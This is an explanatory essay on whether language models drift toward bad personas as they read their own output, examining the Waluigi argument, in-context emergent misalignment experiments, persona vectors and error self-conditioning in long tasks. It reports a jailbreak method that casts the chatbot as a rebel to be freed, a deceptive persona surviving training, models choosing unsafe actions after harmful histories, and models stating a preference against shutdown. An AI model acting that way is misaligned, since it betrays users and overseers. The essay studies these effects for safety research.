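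Suppose the model gives a hostile message a probability of 0.1 when the user is talking to the Assistant and 0.5 when the user is talking to the careless persona. If users were hostile as often as the model predicts, about 10 per cent of the time, the average probability of the careless persona would stay at 0.01. If half of them were hostile, one message would raise the average to 0.027. Users who were friendlier than predicted would lower it. An injected history has a stronger effect of the same kind. An experimenter who writes one off-persona turn into every conversation raises the probability of the careless persona to 0.20 in all of them, whereas ordinary sampling would do so in only 2.5 per cent.

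Nardo's advice on jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its developers' rules, relies on evidence of this kind. Nardo says the user should address the chatbot as people in fiction address a rebel, for example by claiming to belong to the rebellion and to have come to set it free, instead of trying to trick a well-behaved character. Nardo reported that a prompt like this worked in March 2023, and took this as good evidence for the simulator account. The result is evidence that a user can change which character speaks, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's own replies would have changed the character without the user's prompting.

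### Temperature

Software can also alter the probabilities before it draws a token, usually with a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures make likely tokens more likely, and higher ones make unlikely tokens more likely.

For simplicity, this example applies temperature to whole replies. At T = 0.5, the chance of an off-persona first reply falls from 2.5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and the average probability of the careless persona after that first reply is 0.005 instead of 0.01. At T = 2, the chance rises to 14 per cent and the average to 0.032. The model still updates using its original probabilities, so it treats the effect of the temperature setting as evidence about the speaker. Real software changes the probabilities of tokens,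 and these changes can add up differently over a whole reply, so the figures only illustrate how the setting can cause drift in either direction.

### Forgetting old evidence

Several commenters tried to defend the Waluigi argument by pointing to the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. If the oldest replies eventually drop out of the window, evidence from good replies cannot build up forever. One commenter adapted the toy example so that the window holds only the last ten letters and Waluigi writes only B once he has revealed himself. However many As the model has written, Waluigi's probability then never falls below 1/1,025. The model must therefore eventually write a B, and it writes only B from then on.

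The reasoning is correct but leaves out how long the change takes. With Waluigi at 1/1,025, the chance of a B is 1/2,050 per letter, so the average wait is about 2,000 letters. With a window of twenty letters, the average wait is about two million letters, and each further letter in the window doubles it. If each good reply is even modest evidence against Waluigi and the window holds hundreds of them, the wait is far longer than any real conversation. One commenter said that waluigis seemed to emerge sooner than the size of GPT-3's window would explain. Another replied that they had never seen it happen and suspected the quick examples were cherry-picked.

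The rescue also needs a Waluigi who never goes back to writing A. When each persona has a fixed rate of slips, forgetting leaves the average unchanged. Take the extreme case of a model that can see only its last reply. In the earlier example, it slips 2.2 per cent of the time after a good reply and 11.7 per cent of the time after an off-persona one. If 2.48 per cent of replies at one turn are off-persona, then so are 2.48 per cent at the next:

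0.9752 × 0.0225 + 0.0248 × 0.1168 ≈ 0.0248

Longer windows give the same result, because under fixed rates a given run of replies is equally likely at any point in the conversation. But forgetting does keep any single conversation from settling on a persona for good, since a long enough run of good replies pushes every slip out of the window.

### Inexact updating

The martingale holds even if the model is wrong about people. If it overestimates how often careless writers make mistakes, it will also write careless characters who make too many, and the two errors cancel as long as the model wrote all the text. The model drifts on average only if its updates don't match its own predictions.

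A commenter on the Waluigi post suggested that this might happen because many small pieces of evidence are harder to track than one large piece. In the example, a good reply should divide the odds of the careless persona by 1.96, while a slip should multiply them by 25. Suppose the model handles slips correctly but divides the odds by only 1.4 after a good reply, half the proper effect on a logarithmic scale. The average probability of the careless persona then rises from 0.01 to 0.012 after one reply, and rises further with each later reply. This is the closest to what Nardo had in mind, because the model's own text would push it toward the bad persona without any help from users. But it is a guess about how models fail, and a model that gave too little weight to slips would drift the other way.

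Post-training is another reason to expect a mismatch. After it, a model's probabilities no longer have to match how often anything occurs in a body of text, as the coin-flip experiment in the previous section illustrates. Post-training can also have a model write replies and then adjust its weights according to how they were rated, so the condition janus described, that a model never reads its own text while learning, no longer holds. Depending on what developers reward, this training could teach a model to recover from a slip or to stand by what it has already written, and the theory does not predict which.

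Nardo expected post-training to make matters worse. A deceptive waluigi would give the answers that human raters want, so training on their ratings could not remove it. A commenter objected that the same is true of a character who behaves well throughout training and then rants about toaster ovens, which nobody worries about. Surviving training does not make a character stronger. The updating rule supports the objection, since replies that are equally likely from the luigi and the waluigi leave the odds between them unchanged. Nardo answered with experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which several troubling traits, such as stating a preference not to be shut down, generally became more common with more training on human feedback. If those results carry over, they raise the prior of a bad persona, but they don't give a reason for its probability to grow during a conversation.

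### Coins, patients and quiz answers

Whether real models keep their predictions steady while reading their own output is something researchers can measure. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on data where order carries no information, such as repeated flips of the same coin. They illustrate the idea with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the outcome of the next patient directly. It could also first invent results for several other patients, add them to its input and then make the prediction. The invented patients contain no new information, so over many repetitions the two methods should give the same average answer. Formally, for any outcome z and any number of steps k,

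p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n)

This condition is stricter than the one for personas in the previous sections. It requires the predicted data themselves to look the same at every later step, so a persona that behaves for ten turns and then misbehaves would violate it.

In the coin experiments, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time, and had them generate more flips. They compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the calculated range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, models fell outside the range more often. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3, which had not gone through the same post-training. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the difference.

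Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the numbers were drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task written in plain words, where each patient had or lacked a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, and coined the term "introspective hallucinations" for cases where a model's own output changes its predictions on average.

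The researchers expected small errors to add up over long outputs. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 63 per cent. They therefore kept the generated sequences fairly short, so that a failed test would indicate more than accumulated errors. The results transfer poorly to personas because the order of turns in a conversation matters, unlike the order of coin flips, so even an ideal predictor of conversations would fail this test. The models are also several generations old. The experiments do show that a model's own output can shift its average predictions with no user involved, which would not happen with an exact predictor of the data they used.

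A later test used questions closer to ordinary use. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answer a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge in one list, so each answer became part of the input for the next. Because the options were fixed, they could read the exact probability of each one from the model instead of estimating it from samples. The average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off.

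Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that the early shift occurs because one or two answers give the model very little information about how divided it is between the options, which a list of several answers would show. In support of this, the shift largely disappeared when they started the list with five answers that the same model had given independently. They also note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

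The average probability across runs can stay level while individual runs become more extreme, if high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a measure that would detect this. It tests whether a model's belief before reasoning about a question predicts how that belief changes afterwards. If the model updates correctly, the starting belief should not predict the change. The paper uses the term "belief entrenchment" for cases where it does. Applied to conversations, the same measure would show whether a model that has begun to sound careless becomes more careless than its first slips justify.

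The two experiments with repeated output also differ in when the drift occurred. The coin-flipping models strayed more as their output grew longer, whereas the shift in quiz answers came at the beginning and faded. The tasks and models differ too much to say why, but the quiz result shows that a model doesn't always drift further as it reads more of its own text.

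## Tests of persona inference within a conversation

The coin and quiz experiments measured whether a model's predictions change as it reads its own output, but they could not show whether the model had inferred a different speaker. An assistant that has given three wrong dates may get a fourth wrong because the transcript now suggests a careless character, or because the model is continuing a run of wrong dates. An experimenter can separate these explanations by asking about something other than dates.

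If the model is inferring a persona, one kind of deviation should make other kinds more likely too, because the same character would produce both. If it is only copying, which later sections discuss, the same kind of deviation should become more likely but other kinds should not. In the earlier example, suppose the careless persona is careless about everything. Under persona inference, one off-persona turn then also raises the chance of a slip on an unrelated question to 12 per cent, whereas under copying that chance stays at 2.5 per cent.

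The line between copying a pattern and inferring a persona is not perfectly sharp. A model might pick up an abstract pattern, such as answering recklessly, without representing anyone in particular, and a persona appears in the model's behaviour only as a pattern that covers many subjects. Experiments can, however, measure how far a change in behaviour spreads from one subject to others.

### Eight pieces of bad advice

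Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow bad examples change a model's answers to unrelated questions. The insecure-code experiments produced it by fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt can also produce it, without any change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later studied this prompt-only form in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

Researchers took reckless advice about investments and extreme sports from existing datasets and put eight pieces of it into each prompt. They then asked 64 questions, most of them about other topics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer for alignment, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned.

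The main comparison presented the same advice in two ways. In one version, the prompt listed the eight questions and their harmful responses as worked examples, then ended with a new question and an empty response for the model to fill in. In the other, the same responses appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time with the documents. The worked examples raised the rate by 30 percentage points for investments and 32 for sports, and all ten separate sets of eight examples raised it.

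Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so copying might explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 35 questions, excluding finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality and vulnerable people. These questions covered topics such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. After the investment examples, 28.6 per cent of the answers were still misaligned, against 1.1 per cent after the documents, although only 21 of the 35 questions showed any increase. For a user who felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off their social support to force a "sink-or-swim" adaptation after the examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community after the documents.

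A variant that used false beliefs instead of harmful advice is closer to the case of an assistant that makes mistakes. Worked examples of false beliefs produced more misaligned answers than documents containing the same beliefs, by 16 points on Gemini and 12.5 points on Grok 4.1. Copying would not explain why false answers made bad conduct more common. But the experimenters supplied all the examples, which were settled misconceptions, and a speaker who holds eight of them is a more definite character than one who makes one mistake.

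The effect also depends heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker version with false beliefs, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. These results don't show whether such models failed to infer a reckless persona or inferred one but did not adopt it.

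Gemini's response to longer prompts fits poorly with the simplest form of the updating rule. Under that rule, more examples of bad investment advice should always strengthen the case for the reckless persona, but the effect was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as refusals became more common. Perhaps a long run of terrible advice is also evidence that someone is trying to manipulate the model. The rule can explain the result if that hypothesis is added, but it did not predict it.

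### The same advice in real assistant turns

The worked examples were all in one user message. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment more relevant to long conversations, in which they put the harmful answers in earlier turns labelled as the assistant's, each after the question it answered. According to the updating rule, the answers should count most as evidence about the assistant when they appear in those turns.

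The earlier replies had little effect without a request to carry on in the same way. Between 0 and 4.8 per cent of later answers were misaligned, across Gemini and Grok and both kinds of advice. Undercounting by the judge is unlikely to explain these low rates. A person who checked a sample of the experiments' outputs found many bad answers that the judge had missed, but all of them came from conditions with a request to continue.

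The request was to preserve the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier responses. Adding it raised Gemini's rate by about 45 percentage points, whether the advice had appeared in assistant turns or as output from a software tool. Grok's rate did depend on the source. With the request, it reached 35 per cent after investment advice in assistant turns and 19 per cent after sports advice in assistant turns, but stayed below 2 per cent when the same words came from a tool.

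These results show that Gemini can infer a character from examples, but they are weak evidence about whether it would adopt that character unasked. The request never described the attitude to preserve, and the examples covered only one subject, so Gemini had to work out a general disposition and apply it to new topics. When Liu and colleagues gave the same instruction with harmless documents of matching length, no answers were misaligned. But Gemini behaved recklessly on request, much as an assistant might write a villain's lines on request. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern.

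The low rate without a request has several possible explanations. Eight bad replies may be too few to overcome a strong prior for the Assistant. Post-training may have taught the model to recover from a bad history. Or the model may have discounted the replies because experimenters wrote them. If so, replies the model wrote itself might have had more effect, which this experiment cannot rule out.

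*History Anchors* (2026) found a similar dependence on instructions. It tested models on 100 scenarios in which the record already contained three harmful steps and the model had to choose its next action from four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, the same four models chose unsafe actions 91 to 98 per cent of the time.

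Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose unsafe actions without such a sentence, in 76 and 48 per cent of scenarios respectively. *History Anchors* attributes this to a bias toward escalating in pursuit of a goal, which may not depend on having inferred a bad character. All the scenarios test whether a model continues the same kind of conduct. Gemini's high rate here and its very low rate on unrelated questions after harmful assistant turns would be expected if the model persists in a course of action without changing persona, but the two tasks are too different for the comparison to settle whether it does.

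### How fast examples add up

The updating rule also implies that if each example adds equal, independent evidence for a persona, the logarithm of that persona's odds should rise linearly with the number of examples. The persona's probability should then follow an S-shaped curve that stays low at first, climbs quickly and then levels off.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It follows Arora and colleagues in treating learning from examples as Bayesian updating. The researchers filled the history with up to 128 exchanges in which the user asked whether the assistant would make a given statement, and the assistant answered as a chosen persona would. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model then answered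 a question about a new statement. Each persona answered yes to half of the statements and no to the rest, so the model could not match a persona by always giving the same answer.

The researchers fitted this formula to the results, where N is the number of examples:

log(odds of the persona) = b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. When α = 0, each example counts equally, as in the simple updating rule. A positive α makes later examples count for less. The researchers allowed for this because earlier studies had found that the benefit of extra examples diminishes.

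If a persona has a prior probability of 1 per cent and γ = 1, it becomes more likely than not at the fifth example when α = 0, but only at the twenty-second when α = ½. With α = ½, its probability is 3 per cent after one example, 19 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 84. A fairly rapid shift can therefore follow a long stretch with little visible change.

The researchers also steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations, the numbers its layers compute at each token. They built each direction from the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of inputs. Within a moderate range, steering with strength m added a fixed amount, a × m, to the log odds, which moved the whole curve to the left or right. The complete formula predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples each persona needed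 to become more likely than not with a correlation of 0.97. The formula fit Llama-3.1-70B equally well, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the held-out data differed from the fitted data in steering strength but covered the same personas and numbers of examples. The researchers fitted the curve's shape to each persona and did not predict it for new personas. The formula also describes averages over many random sequences of examples better than individual results, so the model may change more abruptly in a single conversation than the smooth curve suggests.

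In a further experiment with no persona, the model learned from examples to label the sentiment of financial news with the labels swapped, such as calling a positive sentence negative. This took more examples, but the same formula fitted with a correlation of 0.96. An S-shaped curve is therefore a sign that evidence is accumulating for some rule, which need not be about who is speaking. Testing the model on new statements about the same trait doesn't settle whether it has inferred a persona, because it could answer them by learning what the trait implies. As with the reckless advice, the experimenters supplied every answer, so the curve does not show how a model responds to its own occasional lapses.

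### Persona weights in the activations

Another approach is to look for the persona inside the network. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, began with a case where the right answer is known. They trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from biased dice. Each sequence came from a single die, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was.

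Researchers computed a task vector for each of three dice by taking the network's average activation after many rolls of that die and subtracting the average over all dice. Partway through a sequence, the activations were close to a weighted mixture of the three vectors, with weights that closely matched the exact posterior probabilities of the dice. When the researchers replaced these weights with random ones, the network's predictions moved toward what the new weights implied. In this simple setting, the network appears to store its probabilities for the dice as weights on a small set of vectors and to use them when predicting.

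They then looked for the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt listed up to 128 first-person statements from one of three personas, a psychopath, a science enthusiast and an agreeable person, and then asked for another statement. The researchers built a vector for each persona from separate lists of 128 statements and measured the weights as a list grew. The weights always add up to one. For lists of psychopathic statements the results were:

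| Statements in the prompt | Weight on the psychopath | Share of variation the three vectors explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Averaged over the three personas, the weight on the correct one rose from one third with no statements to 0.96 with 128. The method largely determines both endpoints. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so each weight is one third by construction. With 128, the prompt is the same kind of list the researchers used to build the vectors, so a working method should give a weight near one. The steady rise in between is more informative, although the three vectors account for no more than a third of the variation with up to 64 statements.

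It is also doubtful that these weights are probabilities. In another test, Yan and colleagues mixed statements from the psychopath and the science enthusiast in lists of 32, and the weight on the psychopath rose almost in proportion to the psychopath's share of the statements. If the weight were the posterior probability that the psychopath had written the whole list, it should be almost exactly one for a list with 24 psychopathic statements and eight scientific ones. Even if each statement were only twice as likely from its own persona as from the other, that list would favour the psychopath by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to one. The measured weights look more like an average of what the statements are about. They could still describe a single speaker who has both traits, but they would then measure the mix of traits rather than confidence that one of several possible speakers wrote the list.

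Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement with five personas, using yes-or-no exchanges like those in the belief-curve study. The weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.70, and its correlation with the model's tendency to answer as that persona was 0.92. Both quantities rise with the number of examples, so a high correlation is not surprising. The researchers present the persona results as observational, and did not alter the persona weights in Llama to see whether its answers would change. The steering experiments show that moving activations along persona-related directions can affect answers, but they do not show that examples in the history affect answers in this way.

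### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which represent a character or trait as a direction in a model's activations, measured from the default Assistant. G. calculated these vectors for 22 characters in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by averaging the activations under an instruction such as "You are a pirate" and comparing them with the average for the unmodified Assistant. The pirate and the dragon are far from the Assistant, while the librarian and the professor are close to it. Related work finds that the main direction of variation among personas, called the Assistant Axis, is associated with the default Assistant.

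For each persona, G. measured how much better the model predicted that persona's summaries of news articles under the matching instruction than as the Assistant. This difference had a correlation of 0.73 with the persona's distance. The vectors therefore contain some information about how different a character's text is from the Assistant's, which a model would need to tell the two apart. But G. explicitly instructed the model to adopt each persona, so the vectors only show where a persona lies when the model is told to adopt it. They do not show a model moving there because of its own earlier replies.

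G. also found signs that the model tracks how unpredictable the text has been. Adding one direction, related to the model's uncertainty about the next token, to the early layers made its probability of claiming to have written a summary vary between about 0.99 and about 0.05, depending on the sign. The effect was strongest when the activations were changed on the tokens before the summary, and most of that effect came from a component that tracks a moving average of uncertainty over the preceding text. Such an average would help the model infer who is speaking, since text it repeatedly fails to predict probably has a different author. The model must also use other cues, because it correctly denies having written famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicts very easily.

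### Surprise that fades

The experiment with the noir detective, pirate captain and drill sergeant comes closest to showing inference as it happens. The assistant instruction caused extra surprise, which had shrunk by token 80.

G. plotted the average surprise over all tokens up to each point, which can make the model appear to adjust later than it did. Suppose the assistant instruction made each of the first 20 tokens one unit more surprising and had no effect on later tokens. The gap between the averages would be one unit at token 20 and still a quarter of a unit at token 80, because the average still includes the early tokens. The model may therefore have adjusted well before token 80. It did adjust to some extent, because the gap narrowed, which would not have happened if the instruction had raised surprise equally on every token.

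One could test whether the model had adjusted to the speaker or only to the vocabulary by following the pirate's answer with a question on which a pirate and a helpful assistant would disagree. The test would measure the probability the model assigns to a pirate's opinion written in plain modern English, which familiarity with nautical words would not help it predict.

The model wrote these answers itself, whereas experimenters supplied the reckless advice and the persona statements. But it wrote them under an instruction to play the role, which makes the text unusually strong evidence of that persona. A model that samples its replies under the assistant instruction will seldom produce a long passage full of tokens that are improbable under that instruction, because it rarely samples such tokens. A real slip is likely to be shorter and more ambiguous than a paragraph in a pirate's voice,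 so it will probably shift the model's predictions less.

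## Errors that lead to more errors in long tasks

A single mistake should shift a model's predictions only a little, but the model has hundreds of chances to make one in a long task, and each mistake stays in the history. To measure the effect of these mistakes, Sinha and colleagues had models repeat a simple step many times. The step was so easy that most models almost never got it wrong the first time.

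### A dictionary and a running sum

The prompt begins with a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn then names one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their values, add them to its previous total and reply with the result. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32. The correct answer is 57 after a turn with "alarm" and "coach", and −39 after a following turn with "doubt" and "cable". The model doesn't need to plan, because the words arrive in order, or use outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in its input, so any failure comes from not carrying out these simple steps correctly.

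Sinha and colleagues score the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model changes its total by the right amount at that turn, even if its earlier total was wrong. For example, if a model writes 60 instead of 57 and then −36, the second turn counts as correct because the total changed by −96, the combined value of "doubt" and "cable". Task accuracy cannot rise as a run goes on, whereas turn accuracy would stay level if the model made mistakes at a constant rate.

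The main experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each turn named one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent task accuracy within 15 turns. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on.

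Most of the difficulty came from looking up values and keeping a running total at the same time. The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add them. When they were given the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly.

### Past errors at turn 100

Turn accuracy might decline because the input gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by injecting histories with a controlled share of wrong totals and measuring turn accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Length cannot explain this additional drop, because the histories had the same number of turns and the same format.

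The experiment isolates the effect of length less well than the effect of errors. On the first turn, the model adds a number to zero, so it only has to look up a value. By turn 100, the total has typically grown to several hundred. Harder sums may therefore cause part of the drop in accuracy seen with an error-free history.

Sinha and colleagues found that larger models handled longer tasks better, but self-conditioning on past errors increased with model size. It also appeared in very large models that answered without reasoning. Larger models may self-condition more because they are better at picking up patterns from their input. In the experiments with persona statements, Llama-3.1-70B likewise needed fewer examples than its 8B version to adopt a persona.

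Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to the personality drift others have reported in conversations, except that here the model drifts toward a personality that makes errors. The history contained wrong totals and the test asked for another total, so their experiment does not show whether the model inferred such a personality or only copied a pattern.

### The horizon to the first error

Sinha and colleagues also ask how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. They begin with a simplified case in which every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the horizon:

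H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps. Halving the error rate, which raises p to 0.995, roughly doubles the horizon to 139. Small improvements in step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish, which is the paper's main point.

The formula assumes that past errors have no effect. To see what changes when they do, suppose a model has an error rate of 1 per cent until its first error and 10 per cent from then on. These rates are invented, but they show which measures self-conditioning can affect over 100 turns:

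| | Always 1% | 1%, then 10% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 4.3 |
| Turn accuracy at turn 100 | 99% | 93% |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 37% |
| Chance of at most three errors | 98% | 50% |

The chance of a flawless run is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, in both cases, because the higher error rate applies only to runs that already contain an error. The same holds for any rates. A model completes t turns without a mistake with probability

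q₁ × q₂ × … × q_t

where each q is the chance of getting that turn right after a history with no mistakes. Errors caused by earlier errors do not enter this product. They lower turn accuracy, but they cannot shorten a horizon that ends at the first error.

Persona inference could even lengthen that horizon. In the earlier example with the Assistant and the careless persona, an average of 2.5 per cent of replies are off-persona at every turn. If slips were independent, the chance of having made none would fall below one half at turn 28. With exact updating, it falls below one half only at turn 34, because each good reply makes later slips less likely. In the table's case, good turns don't make later errors less likely, so the average error rate rises.

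Qwen3-32B's short horizon must therefore have another cause. If its task accuracy fell below 50 per cent by turn 15, its average per-turn accuracy after error-free histories was at most about 95.5 per cent, since 0.955^15 is about 0.5. Past mistakes can't explain those errors, because the histories before them contain none, but length, larger totals or the difficulty of carrying a total could.

For tasks that tolerate up to three errors, however, the table shows that self-conditioning cuts the chance of success from 98 to 50 per cent. Many practical tasks tolerate some errors, because an agent can often undo a mistake or work around it. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B on two tests of multi-step tasks with software tools. Another model, acting as judge, found errors in 79 per cent of runs on one test and 96 per cent on the other, and the agent had limited ability to recover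 from them. A horizon that ends at the first error would count most of these runs as failures, even if the agent later recovered.

### Shorter histories and repeated checking

If errors in a model's input cause later errors, removing them should improve performance. Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the input. For Gemma3-12B, performance improved as the window shrank. They conclude that the window reduces self-conditioning and lets a model keep performing the task for longer.

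This only partly fits the horizon argument. Before the first mistake, there are no errors for the window to remove, so if it lengthened the run up to that mistake, the benefit must have come from something else, most likely the shorter input. Fewer visible errors could also have contributed to any gain in turn accuracy later in the run. Because the window changes both the length of the history and the number of errors in it, we can't tell from the window alone how much each matters. The injected histories at turn 100 are better evidence that errors matter, because they change the errors but keep the number of turns the same.

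*LEAD* (2026) compared truncating the input with splitting a task into isolated steps, using algorithmic tasks and puzzles. Isolating the steps improved reliability more than truncating the input did. This suggests that shortening the input may not be enough on other tasks. However, isolation removes correct earlier work as well as mistakes, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the mistakes.

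A window also works unusually well for the running sum because the only earlier information the model needs is its last total, whereas most conversations depend on facts from further back. The window keeps that total even if it is wrong, so it can reduce new mistakes but not correct an old one.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before going on. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better in the early turns, but the checking produced so much text that they filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models trained to reason showed almost no improvement because they often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Telling models to check their work is therefore a limited remedy here, since the check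 is another long calculation.

### A counter that stays wrong

After a mistake, a model may build correctly on the wrong value, which carries the error forward, or it may become more likely to make a new mistake. Turn accuracy leaves out carried-forward errors, which a study from October 2026 measured directly.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record contained a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capital letters, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stayed in the conversation history, including any mistakes. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines and scored each part of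 the reply separately.

Without interference, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then changed one reply in each of 20 runs, after step 100, to make the counter 10 too high. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model had kept counting correctly from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, typically after one step.

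The uncorrected replies in that later stretch were right by the standard of turn accuracy, since each count was one higher than the last. The experiment shows that an error can persist without causing new errors of the same kind. This is compatible with the running-sum result because Serval changed one counter among more than a hundred correct ones, and adding one is much easier than looking up a value and adding it to a total. The instructions also told the model to carry the count forward, so little in the task called for checking the previous value.

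Other text in the input could break the counter even when the history started clean. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines and rarely recovered. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates, but it also broke the counter in every run. In a later 200-step experiment with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when an exact reminder of the count came before each message, but 19 of 20 runs had errors when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder.

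A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, four returned to the right count and stayed there, four returned for at least five steps but later went wrong again, and one recovered only briefly. In another five, the model never returned to the right count and continued from its own wrong number despite the reminder. The remaining run ended too soon to judge. The reminders that worked also required the experimenter to know the right count, which might not be available in a deployed system.

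The ledger results are also evidence on whether one kind of mistake leads to others. With the irrelevant text, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies on one machine had a wrong counter. The error rate for the sums and codes was 0.58 per cent, against 0.77 per cent without the text, a difference within the range of chance. That rate should have risen if the model had inferred that the speaker was generally careless. On the other machine, the data could not rule out a moderate increase.

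Serval did not design this comparison to test personas, and it is a weak test of them. After a single slip, a counter can be wrong for hundreds of steps while still rising by one each time, so the record does not look especially careless. The irrelevant text might also have affected the sums in ways unrelated to the history. Still, a history full of the model's own wrong counts did not produce an obvious decline in the rest of its work.

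Serval also looked at whether earlier mistakes explained why the model got worse at recognising duplicates. The rate of these errors rose from about 0.2 per cent per step before step 200 to 1.1 per cent after it, counting each run only up to its first such error. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the rate still rose, from about 0.1 to between 1.2 and 1.3 per cent. So the increase does not require past errors. But that analysis, which Serval added after seeing the data, included only five late errors on each machine. The task also got harder by design, because codes could reappear 150 or 300 steps later only once a run was long enough.

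### Models that reason first

Thinking models, trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, were the clearest exception in the running-sum experiment. When Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on in the Qwen3 models, turn accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of the error rate in the history, even when every earlier total was wrong.

The thinking models must mostly have added the next value to the last total they saw, even when that total was false. Turn accuracy counts a reply as right if it changes the previous total by the right amount, so a model that worked out the true sum from the beginning would be marked wrong after a false total. Thinking prevented earlier errors from causing new ones but left the existing error in place.

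Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may make them less likely to continue patterns in the context. Alternatively, they may be protected because the software removes the reasoning behind earlier answers from the history, so they approach each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to earlier turns.

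An experiment with Gemma3 models shows that writing out reasoning is not enough to stop earlier errors from leading to more. These models can reason when prompted, but Sinha and colleagues do not class them as thinking models. After a history of bare answers, they stopped writing out their reasoning even though the instructions still asked for it, which is self-conditioning on format rather than on errors. The researchers therefore added worked reasoning to the history, and when that reasoning contained errors, the models still became less accurate. Thinking models might resist this effect because of their training or because their earlier reasoning is removed from the history. The result fits both explanations, since the Gemma3 models lacked that training and could also see the earlier reasoning. Testing a thinking model with its earlier, faulty reasoning left in the history would help to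 separate the two explanations.

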